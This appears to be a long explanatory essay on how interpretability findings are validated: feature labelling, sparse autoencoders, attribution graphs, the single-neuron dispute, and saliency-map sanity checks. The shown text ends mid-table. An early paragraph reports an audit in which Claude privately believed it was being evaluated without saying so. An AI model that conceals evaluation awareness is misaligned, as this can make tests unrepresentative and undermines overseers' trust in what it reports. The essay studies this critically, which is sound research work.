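# Researcher Judgment as Ground Truth in Interpretability Validation

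## What interpretability research claims and how claims are checked

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs are good, so engineers can know exactly how a network was trained without knowing what it learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. Mechanistic interpretability tries to close that gap by studying a network's internal parts as well as its answers.

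Some interpretability claims are about a single unit, such as the claim that it responds to legal terminology. Others are about several parts working together, or the state of a whole model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an audit that Anthropic carried out before releasing its model Claude Opus 4.6, and reports cases where Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". Such claims now matter in practice. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted over the past year from the long-term aim of fully understanding networks toward present-day safety work, including investigating why a model misbehaved.

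### Activations, neurons and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model produces a list of numbers for every token, called an activation vector. Each number is the activation of one unit, meaning its output on that input. People cannot tell what an activation vector represents just by looking at its numbers.

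The obvious place to start is the single unit, or neuron. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use "neuron" in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* to mean one unit in the middle of a layer's multilayer perceptron, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. A researcher can collect the inputs that make a neuron most active and look for what they share, but sometimes they seem to share nothing. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* recounts the best-known case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

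One explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has units, and does so by giving each concept a direction: a fixed pattern spread across the whole activation vector. Researchers call a direction or unit a feature when they propose that it stands for one concept. To find candidate features they often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of a large set:

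$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $z_j$ is how active that feature is on this input, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. Most of the $z_j$ are zero, which is what "sparse" means. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B. Between 80 and 320 features were active at a time, depending on the setting. Training rewards an SAE for accurate reconstruction and for using few features. Neither reward depends on what the features mean, so somebody has to look at them afterwards and say what they are.

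Researchers again disagree about whether the field needed SAEs at all. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAE features do. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that the picture changes with scale. Across 23 open models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Measurement cannot settle part of this dispute, because the 90 percent depends, as Cammarata acknowledges, on how many weak activations one counts and on what one views as "one thing".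 Tigges and colleagues make the same point about the word "polysemantic". Researchers could count a neuron that responds to ferries, trains and buses as having three jobs or one.

### Attention heads, circuits and interventions

Neurons and SAE features describe what is present at one token. To use information from elsewhere in the text, a language model relies on attention heads, which select other tokens (in most language models, earlier ones) and copy information from them. After "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary", and finding it requires tracking which name has already appeared twice. Wang and colleagues traced this task in 2023 to a group of interacting attention heads. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a standard example of a circuit, a set of components said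 to carry out a particular task together.

Anthropic (2025) defines features as interpretable building blocks that the model uses in its computations, and circuits as the processes by which those features interact. The definition of a feature assumes that a person can interpret it and that the model uses it, both of which a study has to show.

Researchers test whether a network uses a component or feature by changing the network's activations while it runs. In ablation, they set a component's activation to zero or to its average value and measure how the output changes. In activation patching, they copy an activation recorded on one input into the model's run on another, and check whether the output shifts toward the one the first input produced. In steering, they add a feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text, and check whether the text changes as they would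 expect from the feature's label.

### From examples to a label

Labels usually come from a page of examples. The page below is invented, but its layout is typical. The bold word marks the token where the feature is active.

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| The 6.40 ferry is **cancelled** because of high winds | 9.1 |
| Organizers have **postponed** the marathon until May | 8.7 |
| Saturday's match was **abandoned** with the pitch under water | 8.2 |
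| The museum is **closed** on Mondays | 3.0 |
| She **declined** the invitation | 2.2 |
| Trains are running **late** again | 1.9 |

Below the examples, the page lists the output words the feature promotes: "due", "until", "because", "amid", "indefinitely". Software produces this list by comparing the feature's direction with the direction the model uses for each word in its vocabulary.

The first three rows, the top-activating examples, suggest the label "events cancelled or postponed". Some weaker rows don't fit, such as the one about a museum that closes every Monday, where nothing has been cancelled. The researcher can dismiss those rows as noise or widen the label to "something will not happen as hoped". The output words suggest a third label, since every bold word is one after which a writer might give a reason or a new date. Perhaps the feature prepares the model to give that reason,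 and the label should be "an explanation is about to follow". Each label fits some of the evidence on the page, and the choice depends on how far down the list the researcher reads and which half of the page the researcher trusts.

Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates, more weakly, for other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Some of its activity seemed unrelated but turned out to come just before the word "boat". The analysis tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model toward the word "John" in two unrelated settings: text about the evangelist and text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automatic description based on the inputs that activate the neuron does not mention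 John.

### Four questions about a label

Suppose the researcher settles on the label "events cancelled or postponed". We can ask whether the label sounds right, whether it predicts when the feature is active, whether it describes something the model uses, and whether it helps with a task. People often answer one of these questions and write as though they had answered another. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, makes similar distinctions and stresses that success on one does not imply success on the next.

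One way to check a label is to see whether it seems right to a reader who looks at the examples. Psychologists call this face validity, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) defines as results that look plausible. The check takes little effort but shows little, because the examples that suggested the label cannot also test it. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade a label that rests only on selected activating examples as weak evidence.

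Predictions have to be tested on new text. The feature should be active on "the airline scrapped tonight's flight" and inactive on "cancel the common factor in the fraction", which contains the right word but describes no event. Near misses like this matter more than easy cases. When Tigges and colleagues gave a language model their neuron descriptions, it could tell passages on which a neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text seldom resembles those passages, though, so a rather vague description might also do well. In a harder test, the model guessed the neuron's activity token by token. On inputs where the neuron was strongly active, substituting those guesses for its real activity undid 73 percent of the repairable damage caused by removing it. Researchers now commonly have language models make such predictions and then score them.

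A label can pass both tests and still describe something the model does not use. Hu and colleagues distinguish information that a network represents from information that it uses, and cite earlier work in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require. Ablation helps distinguish the two. If removing the feature makes "due" and "until" less likely after "the ferry is cancelled", the feature matters to that output. But the feature may not represent cancelled events, since removing a feature that prepares for an explanation would produce the same drop. A small effect does not prove that the feature is unused either, because after researchers ablate an attention head, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. Patching can mislead in the opposite direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues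 in which a patch changed the model's answer but identified the wrong mechanism, because it acted through a route that had been inactive until the patch activated it.

Papers tend to claim too much at this step. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) used language models to compare 186 claims from papers with what the papers' methods could establish. Four of the models judged between 34 and 51 percent of the claims they were given to be too strong. The models agreed with one another only moderately, so these figures are rough.

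Usefulness is a separate question. A ferry company could use the invented feature to sort its incoming mail regardless of what the model does with it. Whether a feature is useful depends on the task and on the alternatives. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons chosen by their labels generally detect harmful text better than keyword search does, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of features that track which language a text is in. Strengthening that information helps to control the language a model writes in, while removing it helps a search engine match documents across languages. In one benchmark of language control, a simple direction computed without an SAE scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for the SAE version, but the two methods acted on different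 layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

### Ground truth, reliability and validity

To mark an answer right or wrong, a checker needs ground truth, the standard treated as correct. Ground truth is available for two of the four questions. For prediction, it is the feature's recorded activations, which anyone with access to the model can look up. For a task such as sorting mail, a person can say which messages concern cancellations. The only standard for whether a label sounds right is the reader's opinion. There is a true answer to whether the label describes what the model uses, but nobody knows it.

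No one designed a given direction to represent cancelled events, so researchers have no specification to consult. Chanin (2026) writes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the "true features" of a language model are unknown. The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the evidence often fails to single out one explanation, even in principle. Many descriptions can fit the same recorded activations. Interventions do not always distinguish between them, because a large network may contain several pathways that can each produce the behavior, and an experiment can find one and miss the others.

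Researchers can check a method against known answers by making the data themselves. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on them. When some features were common and others rare, as in real models, the SAEs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data, which would normally be considered respectable. Yet three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. Other researchers plant a mechanism in a model so that they know what a method should find. Both approaches provide known answers only for the features or mechanisms that the researchers put in.

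Without an answer key, researchers fall back on measurements, which need to be both reliable and valid. A measurement is reliable if repeated or independent measurements give the same answer, and valid if it captures what it is said to capture. Random error lowers reliability, while systematic error lowers validity. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms heavy is reliable but not valid. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the concern with validity to psychology, which studies things nobody can observe directly, such as personality traits. Much the same is true of the features that interpretability researchers study.

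Chanin found that targeted probe perturbation, a standard test of SAEs, can give consistent but misleading scores. The test is supposed to measure how well an SAE keeps different concepts in different features. It trains small classifiers for several concepts, switches off the features that one classifier depends on most, and scores how much more this harms that classifier than the others. With 500 features switched off, five runs on the same SAE gave an average score of 0.345 with a standard deviation of only 0.010. But when Chanin followed other SAEs through training, the score fell as training went on, so by this measure an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

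*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the instrument. The same number can be good evidence that a label predicts a feature's activity but poor evidence that the model uses the concept. Agreement among several measures does not solve this problem, since *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that indicators may agree only because they share a bias. If five researchers each see only the top three rows of the invented page, they will all write "cancelled events", and their agreement will be better evidence about those rows than about the feature. Most evaluation still relies on this kind of material. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) observes that existing methods for judging SAEs on image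 models rely largely on proxy measures or inspection by eye.

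## Where the researcher's judgment enters a result

People make at least six kinds of choice between training a network and publishing a finding. Before a researcher labels the invented ferry feature, for example, someone has picked it out of thousands and decided how many examples the page should show. Afterwards, someone decides whether to include it in the paper.

| Choice | What it could change for the ferry feature |
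|---|---|
| Which units to inspect | A researcher who sets aside rarely active features may never open its page |
| Which examples to display | The top three rows all concern cancelled events, and the next three do not |
| What label to give | "Events cancelled or postponed" and "an explanation is about to follow" both fit |
| What counts as a match | The museum that closes on Mondays is either a miss or a weak hit |
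| How to group components | A researcher may merge it with a feature for late trains and call the pair "disruption" |
| Which cases to print | It appears in the paper, and a feature that nobody could label does not |

Every study requires these choices, but readers usually see only their outcome. The best way to see how researchers make them is to read a paper whose authors wrote most of them down.

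### The human ratings in *Towards Monosemanticity*

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. Their main claim was that the resulting features are much easier to interpret than the model's own neurons.

Human judgment helped the team at Anthropic choose how to evaluate its SAEs and was also part of the evaluation. Before comparing anything, the team had trained many SAEs and needed to tell good ones from bad. It tried a measure from information theory but dropped it because the measure generally failed to track how interpretable the features seemed to the team. It relied instead on several signals. Manual inspection was first on its list, which also included reconstruction error, how often features were active, and toy models with known answers.

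The team focused on one SAE with 4,096 features and set aside 460 of them, 168 that were never active and 292 that were active on fewer than one example in a million. They had a technical reason to exclude the very rare features, which they regard as an artifact of training, but they also report that almost none of those features make sense to a person. Their later claims about the typical feature apply to the remaining 89 percent.

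The paper's detailed case studies cover features for Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew, and base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. The authors say they cherry-picked these four because a simple program can recognize each kind of text, which gives an outside standard. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active. The correlation between each feature's activity and the program's output was 0.8 for DNA, 0.74 for Arabic, 0.55 for Hebrew, and 0.38 for base64.

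Where the feature and the program disagreed, the team read examples and mostly judged the feature to be right. The DNA program rejected "TGG AGT" because of the space in the middle, while the feature was active on it. They thought the base64 program was too broad because it also accepted hexadecimal strings, for which the SAE has a separate feature. Both explanations are sensible, but a person still decided that a low correlation here counted against the program and not against the label.

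Most features have no such program. For those, the authors write, "we do not have any metric we trust more than human judgment", so one of them, Adam Jermyn, scored a sample of features and neurons by hand, blinded. The team had noticed that many neurons seem to have a single function when judged only by their top-activating examples, and that its own earlier work had relied too heavily on those examples. So they divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. The work was slow, and Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons.

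Jermyn drew up the rubric with a colleague, Nick Turner. The rater looks at the unit's activations and the output words it promotes, writes down an interpretation, and awards up to 3 points for confidence in it, up to 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fit it, up to 3 for how well the output words fit it, and up to 3 for how specific it is. The rater can add one more point if some output words do not fit but their effects clearly differ in size from those of the words that do. The maximum is 14 because a unit with full marks for output words has no misfits and cannot earn the extra point.

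The median feature interval scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about it.

A score of 12 reflects face validity, since the rater grades an interpretation against the material that suggested it. The rubric guards against vague interpretations up to a point. Suppose a rater labels the ferry feature "events cancelled or postponed" and gives the label 3 for specificity and 3 for how well the tokens fit. The label "something will not happen as hoped" might get 1 for specificity and 5 for fit. The totals are equal, and the rubric gives no way to tell which label is right.

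A rating of 0 is harder to interpret because it means the rater failed to find something. How often raters fail depends on their time and tools. The authors mention features that made no sense to them at first but became clear on closer inspection.

Blinding removes one obvious bias, provided the rater really cannot tell features from neurons. Someone who had spent months with both could probably often guess. For example, one of the model's neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, which does not look like an SAE feature. Because there was only one rater, we also can't know whether a second would have given the same scores. Later blinded studies with several raters were able to check this. The effective sample is also smaller than the 412 intervals scored, because Jermyn scored two or three intervals per unit on average, and all the intervals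 of a unit share one interpretation. The cutoff was subjective too, as the authors say that "very subjectively" they found features quite interpretable above a score of 8.

These weaknesses would matter a good deal if the medians had been 8 and 6, but a mild preference for features seems unlikely to have produced medians of 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Two automated tests that used Anthropic's model Claude in place of Jermyn also favored features. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher invited to comment, trained an SAE on a different one-layer model and found a significant fraction of its features interpretable, though he also judged them by reading them. On this evidence, people find the features of this small model far easier to read than its neurons. The ratings were less suited to showing whether the typical feature has only one meaning.

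### A control judged by eye

The authors saw that they might also be misled by a feature that looks meaningful because it reflects patterns in the text, regardless of what the model has learned. To test this, they shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model learned in training, and trained an SAE on the scrambled model.

Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others were active on odd subsets of recognizable material such as computer code. The researchers report that they could not find interpretations that made much sense for features other than the single-token ones, and they invite readers to look for themselves. They conclude that training creates richer structure than the text alone would supply.

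This was the right control to run, and few claims about features mean much without one. But the people who judged the features knew which model they were looking at and had a stake in the result. They may have tried less hard to make sense of features they expected to be meaningless. The blinded 14-point procedure was available and would have suited this comparison at least as well as it suited the one with neurons. An automated score might not have settled the matter, since common ones can miss the difference between a trained model and a random one.

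Better evidence came from the features' effects. An SAE is trained only on activations, not on what the model does with them, so nothing in its training makes a feature's effect on the output match the inputs that activate it. Yet switching off the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and holding a feature at a high value made the model produce text that, in the authors' reading, matched the feature's label. The authors also trained a second model from a different random starting point and searched its SAE for counterparts. The activations of the closest match to the Arabic feature had a correlation of 0.91 with the original's.

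### Choosing and grouping in attribution graphs

In 2025 Anthropic moved from studying single features to studying how they work together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for producing attribution graphs, each of which maps how a model arrived at one output on one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each active feature is a point on the graph, and each line is the effect of one feature on another. Even after software removes the less important parts, a graph often has hundreds of points and tens of thousands of lines. People then reduce it to the published diagram, which has perhaps a dozen boxes.

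A person first labels the features. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. The person then groups features into what the papers call supernodes. For instance, when the model abbreviates "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the abbreviation, so the person puts all three in one supernode.

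The researchers group features by whatever they share that is "important for the claim we are making about the mechanism". They tried clustering algorithms, but none could produce all the groupings they needed. A box in another diagram, for the basketball player Michael Jordan, includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. The researchers put it there because it also responds to Jordan, and nothing else about it matters on that prompt. They did not measure how coherent the groups are, and they leave readers to judge. They also did not measure how much of the model's behavior the simplified diagrams account for, because the diagrams deliberately leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features registering that a prompt is about arithmetic.

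Researchers who can group features to suit a claim are likely to end up with groups that support it. Intervention experiments help protect against this, and Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of altering the features. In one example, the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph suggests that it goes from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which can be recognized as the right city without a rubric.

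Other matches are less clean. When asked for 36 + 59, the model normally answers 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, it answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers advise caution about such numerical explanations, but call the results as a whole largely consistent with the graph. In the abbreviation example, they also chose the range of layers where suppressing each group of features affected the answer most, which tends to make the result look stronger. In a broader test that left less to the researchers' discretion, the influence that the graphs predicted between pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature.

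Judgment matters more in the choice of cases. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They built the tool and judged for themselves whether its insight was satisfying, and they say the share is difficult to quantify precisely. They describe the cases in the paper, which come from the successful quarter, as a biased sample. They tried to run the follow-up experiments only after settling on a case, so at least they were not picking cases because they had passed.

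*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* is also frank about what such cases can prove. In its best-known example, the model chooses a rhyme word before writing the line that ends with it. When the team suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". This is good evidence that the model sometimes plans ahead, but it doesn't show how often, because the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have improvised, or it may have planned words for which the tool lacked features, and the method can't distinguish between the two.

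### The dispute over single neurons

Three years after Jermyn's results of zero, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main function. Cammarata compares this estimate with Jermyn's results and with a 2023 OpenAI project in which about 1.7 percent of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, but the standard also changed. The researchers counted different things and reached their figures in different ways.

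| Source | Figure | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 0 out of 14 | Median neuron in a one-layer model | One rater could form no hypothesis |
| Cammarata | Roughly 90 percent | Neurons in Qwen3-32B with one main job, each sign counted separately | Preliminary audits |
| Shone and Dunlap | About 1 percent or less | Sampled cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | Reading what neurons contribute to the output |
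| Tigges and colleagues | 2.9 percent | Increase in prediction error after removing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations | Direct measurement |

The 90 percent comes from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits. About another 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata examined some sets more closely, looking only at strong activations, and found that about 97 percent were not arbitrary mixtures, but those samples were small. Cammarata gives little weight to the 90 percent figure and at one point removed it, then restored it because early reviewers felt lost without even a rough number.

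A neuron's score depends heavily on how the researcher treats examples that don't seem to fit its label. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who had watched this happen during training would see one function that had been extended. Someone who saw only the final examples, as Jermyn did in 2023, might see two unrelated functions and give the neuron a lower score. Cammarata also reports that apparently unrelated activity nearly always makes sense on closer study. That may well be true, but researchers seldom study a label as closely when it looks right the first time, so second looks will tend to raise scores.

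The 1 percent found by Shone and Dunlap is consistent with Cammarata, but it is weaker support than it seems because their test only checks whether a neuron does unrelated things at the same time. A neuron that did five unrelated things on five different occasions would pass every time. They also judge a neuron by what it adds to the output, whereas earlier researchers mostly looked at what activates it. The neuron that promotes "John" for both the evangelist and the password-cracking program has one job if judged by its output and two if judged by what activates it. There are good reasons to care about output, but switching to it changes what "unrelated" means, which can change the percentage as much as a new discovery about the neurons can.

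Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, try to rely less on such intuitions. They group a neuron's activity by the other components it interacts with, whether or not the texts are similar, and find that most neurons have a single group or one that far outweighs the rest. Someone still has to decide when two patterns of interaction are alike enough to count as one group.

The sparsity measurements are different, because anyone can repeat them without interpreting any neurons. To compare models of different sizes, inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9 percent increase in error for each model. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within that limit fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. Critics and supporters can still disagree about what these numbers imply.

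The choice of text also affects the result. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises the same issue about the Goodfire work and points out that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate trouble in unfamiliar situations. Observing that a neuron looks clean on ordinary web text doesn't show how it behaves in those situations.

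### How common the practice is

Anthropic and Goodfire say more about their choices than most, which makes them easy to criticize, but the wider field looks no better. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched the literature on explainable AI and found 18,254 papers, of which 128 (0.7 percent) included some form of study with human participants. The search covered much more than mechanistic interpretability, and some of the other papers may have used a different kind of test rather than relying on their authors' impressions. Still, the count shows how rarely researchers check whether an explanation makes sense to people who did not write it.

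Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, complains that interpretability researchers often declare a method successful because its output looked reasonable when they inspected it. He would rather judge methods by whether they help with practical engineering tasks. His objection applies less to the attribution-graph papers, where researchers followed inspection with interventions, than to the scrambled-model control, where they relied on inspection alone.

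### The defense of qualitative work

Olah and Jermyn, who both worked on the 2023 study, give the fullest reply in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. Jermyn is the rater who gave the 12s and 0s. They argue that inspection should be central to interpretability because the field is young. Biologists saw cells long before anyone counted white blood cells to study cancer, and chemists knew of spectral lines, the bright or dark lines that appear when light is split into its colors, well before Niels Bohr explained them through the orbits of electrons. Most researchers train in mature fields, where people have agreed on what to measure. Interpretability researchers have not even agreed on whether "feature" is a useful idea, so habits from those fields may mislead them.

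Olah and Jermyn are particularly wary of single numbers. Very different datasets can share the same mean, standard deviation and correlation, as Anscombe's quartet shows. A researcher can also measure something carefully, with error bars, without establishing that it tracks the property of interest. When their own team tried a new way of training SAEs, the summary statistics looked promising, and the team realized the statistics were misleading only when people read the features.

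Numbers are also most useful for deciding between hypotheses that somebody has already thought of. A physicist in the 1800s who wanted to explain why the Sun shines could have tested every available theory and still missed nuclear physics. Olah and Jermyn argue that researchers in this position need to look at rich data to find out what the hypotheses should be.

Olah and Jermyn distinguish real observations from wishful thinking by looking for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that neither chance nor the instrument could have produced it. Robert Hooke's seventeenth-century drawings of cells were too intricate to be explained by a flaw in the lens, and they would have been just as convincing if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first. The pattern must come from the thing under study, however. They warn that some saliency maps, which highlight the parts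 of an image that supposedly matter to a network, look structured mainly because the original image is. They also say that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative research, and they have no objection to using numbers where appropriate.

This is a good argument for looking, and the failed training method shows what can happen to people who don't. It is also a good argument for believing claims that something exists. One convincing case of a model planning a rhyme is enough to show that models can do it, however many poems the researchers discarded. But the comparison of 12 with 0 and the estimate of 90 percent are claims about how common something is, and they depend heavily on what the researchers discarded.

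The warning about saliency maps also applies more widely than Olah and Jermyn suggest. Text has structure, as images do, so a page of coherent examples may reflect the text that went into the model, as "span" and "file" did in the scrambled model. Researchers need to know what the same method finds in a network that has learned nothing before they can appeal to a feature's striking structure.

History supports the defense only in part, because we remember the observations that held up. In 1868 astronomers saw a yellow line in the Sun's spectrum that matched no known element. In 1895 the chemist William Ramsay obtained a gas on Earth, helium, that gave the same line. Bohr's theory later let physicists calculate where the lines of hydrogen should fall and compare the results with measurements. In 1903, however, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new radiation, N-rays, which he detected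 by watching for a faint spark to brighten. Other scientists soon saw the effect too. The following year the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the experiment required, and in the dark the observers went on reporting the same readings.

Interpretability has some checks of this kind. A scrambled model can serve the same purpose as Wood's missing prism, provided the people judging it don't know it is scrambled. Finding the Arabic feature again in a second model is a form of replication, although both models learned from the same text. Interventions such as swapping Texas for California are better checks because their result doesn't depend on the observer. The field has no equivalent of Ramsay's gas, an independent way to establish what a feature in an ordinary model represents and compare it with the label.

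A researcher can observe something real and misinterpret it for years. In 2019 Olah and Cammarata found a circuit in an image model in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal across several dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car signal in this unlikely place for later neurons to read, and the circuit became a standard illustration of why single neurons cannot be understood. Cammarata now writes that nothing in the network reads that combination of neurons, and that this was the only such circuit they published and the only one Cammarata ever saw.

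## How inspection by eye has misled researchers

Misreadings like that of the car circuit have several causes. The best known is confirmation bias, which Nickerson (1998) describes in *Confirmation Bias* as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor a belief, an expectation or "a hypothesis in hand". People can do this without wanting any particular answer. The entry on *confirmation bias* on the website Behavioral Economics connects it with a tendency to rely on information that comes early, and a feature page shows the strongest examples first.

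### How a first label guides the reading of a page

In the invented ferry feature, the researcher reads about the cancelled ferry, the postponed marathon and the abandoned match, and by the third row has settled on the label "events cancelled or postponed". The fourth row is the museum that closes on Mondays. Someone without a label might wonder what "closed" and "cancelled" have in common, but a researcher who already has one is more likely to ask whether a closed museum could count as a cancelled event. It nearly could, since somebody's visit will not take place. The declined invitation nearly counts too, and a late train is a sort of postponed one. Even the output words "due" and "because" seem to fit, as cancellation notices usually give a reason.

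Suppose the researcher then tries the obvious new sentences, "the concert was called off" and "the launch has been delayed", and the feature is active on both. The rival label, "an explanation is about to follow", predicts the same result. "He was exhausted" would be a better test, because nothing in it is cancelled but a reason may well come next. A researcher with only one label in mind has no reason to try that sentence.

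Each of these steps is reasonable, so the researcher making the error has trouble noticing it. If the page had listed the weakest examples first, the same researcher might have started with "closed", "declined" and "late", settled on "someone or something is unavailable", and found that the ferry fitted that as well.

### Saliency maps that survived the loss of the model

The best-documented failure involves saliency maps, the highlighted images that Olah and Jermyn warned about. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much a slight change to each pixel would change the network's score for a class. By 2018 researchers had proposed many refinements, often guided by how good the pictures looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the pictures depended on the network at all.

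The first test replaced the weights of a trained image classifier, Inception v3, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back. A map that reflects what the network learned should change as the learning disappears. The second test shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them until it was right on more than 95 percent of those images. Such a network can only memorize, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map cannot explain how images relate to those labels.

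Adebayo and colleagues tested whether each method's maps changed when they randomized parts of the network. Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, a method that produces a coarse heatmap from one of the network's last layers. Guided Backpropagation and a hybrid of it with GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed, however much of the network was randomized.

Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, gave a more confusing result. The second is easy to write down:

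$$E(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial \mathbf{x}}$$

The gradient-times-input method multiplies each pixel of an image by the gradient of the network's score for a class with respect to that pixel. Randomizing the network turns the gradient into something close to noise, but the gradient is still multiplied by the image. Wherever a pixel is zero, the product is zero too, so the map of a handwritten digit on a black background will show the digit regardless of what the network has learned.

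In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several stages of randomization. But the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, when the calculation distinguished pixels that counted for the class from those that counted against it. The outline that people recognize was still there after the part of the map that depended on the network had gone.

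Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no network or training, and found them very similar. They explained the similarity for a network with a single layer of small filters. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are switched on, and that pattern is the same all over a uniform patch but different along an edge, so edges stand out even with random filters. Confirmation bias helps explain why people accepted the resulting outlines as evidence, since a viewer who expects the bird to matter takes its outline as confirmation.

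The test has since become routine. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, presents it as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy. Researchers sometimes treat passing as stronger evidence than that. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new method, finds that the maps change considerably after randomization, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". But passing shows only that a map depends on the network, not that it is correct. A method that converted the weights into meaningless static would also produce different maps for different weights.

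### Believing wrong predictions

A map can depend on the network and still mislead the person looking at it. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. In the agreement task, participants saw an image, the model's prediction and an explanation of that prediction, and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to use the explanation instead of their own knowledge of, for example, birds.

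They tested four methods. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to patches from earlier images. The table gives the share of predictions that participants believed.

| Images and method | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
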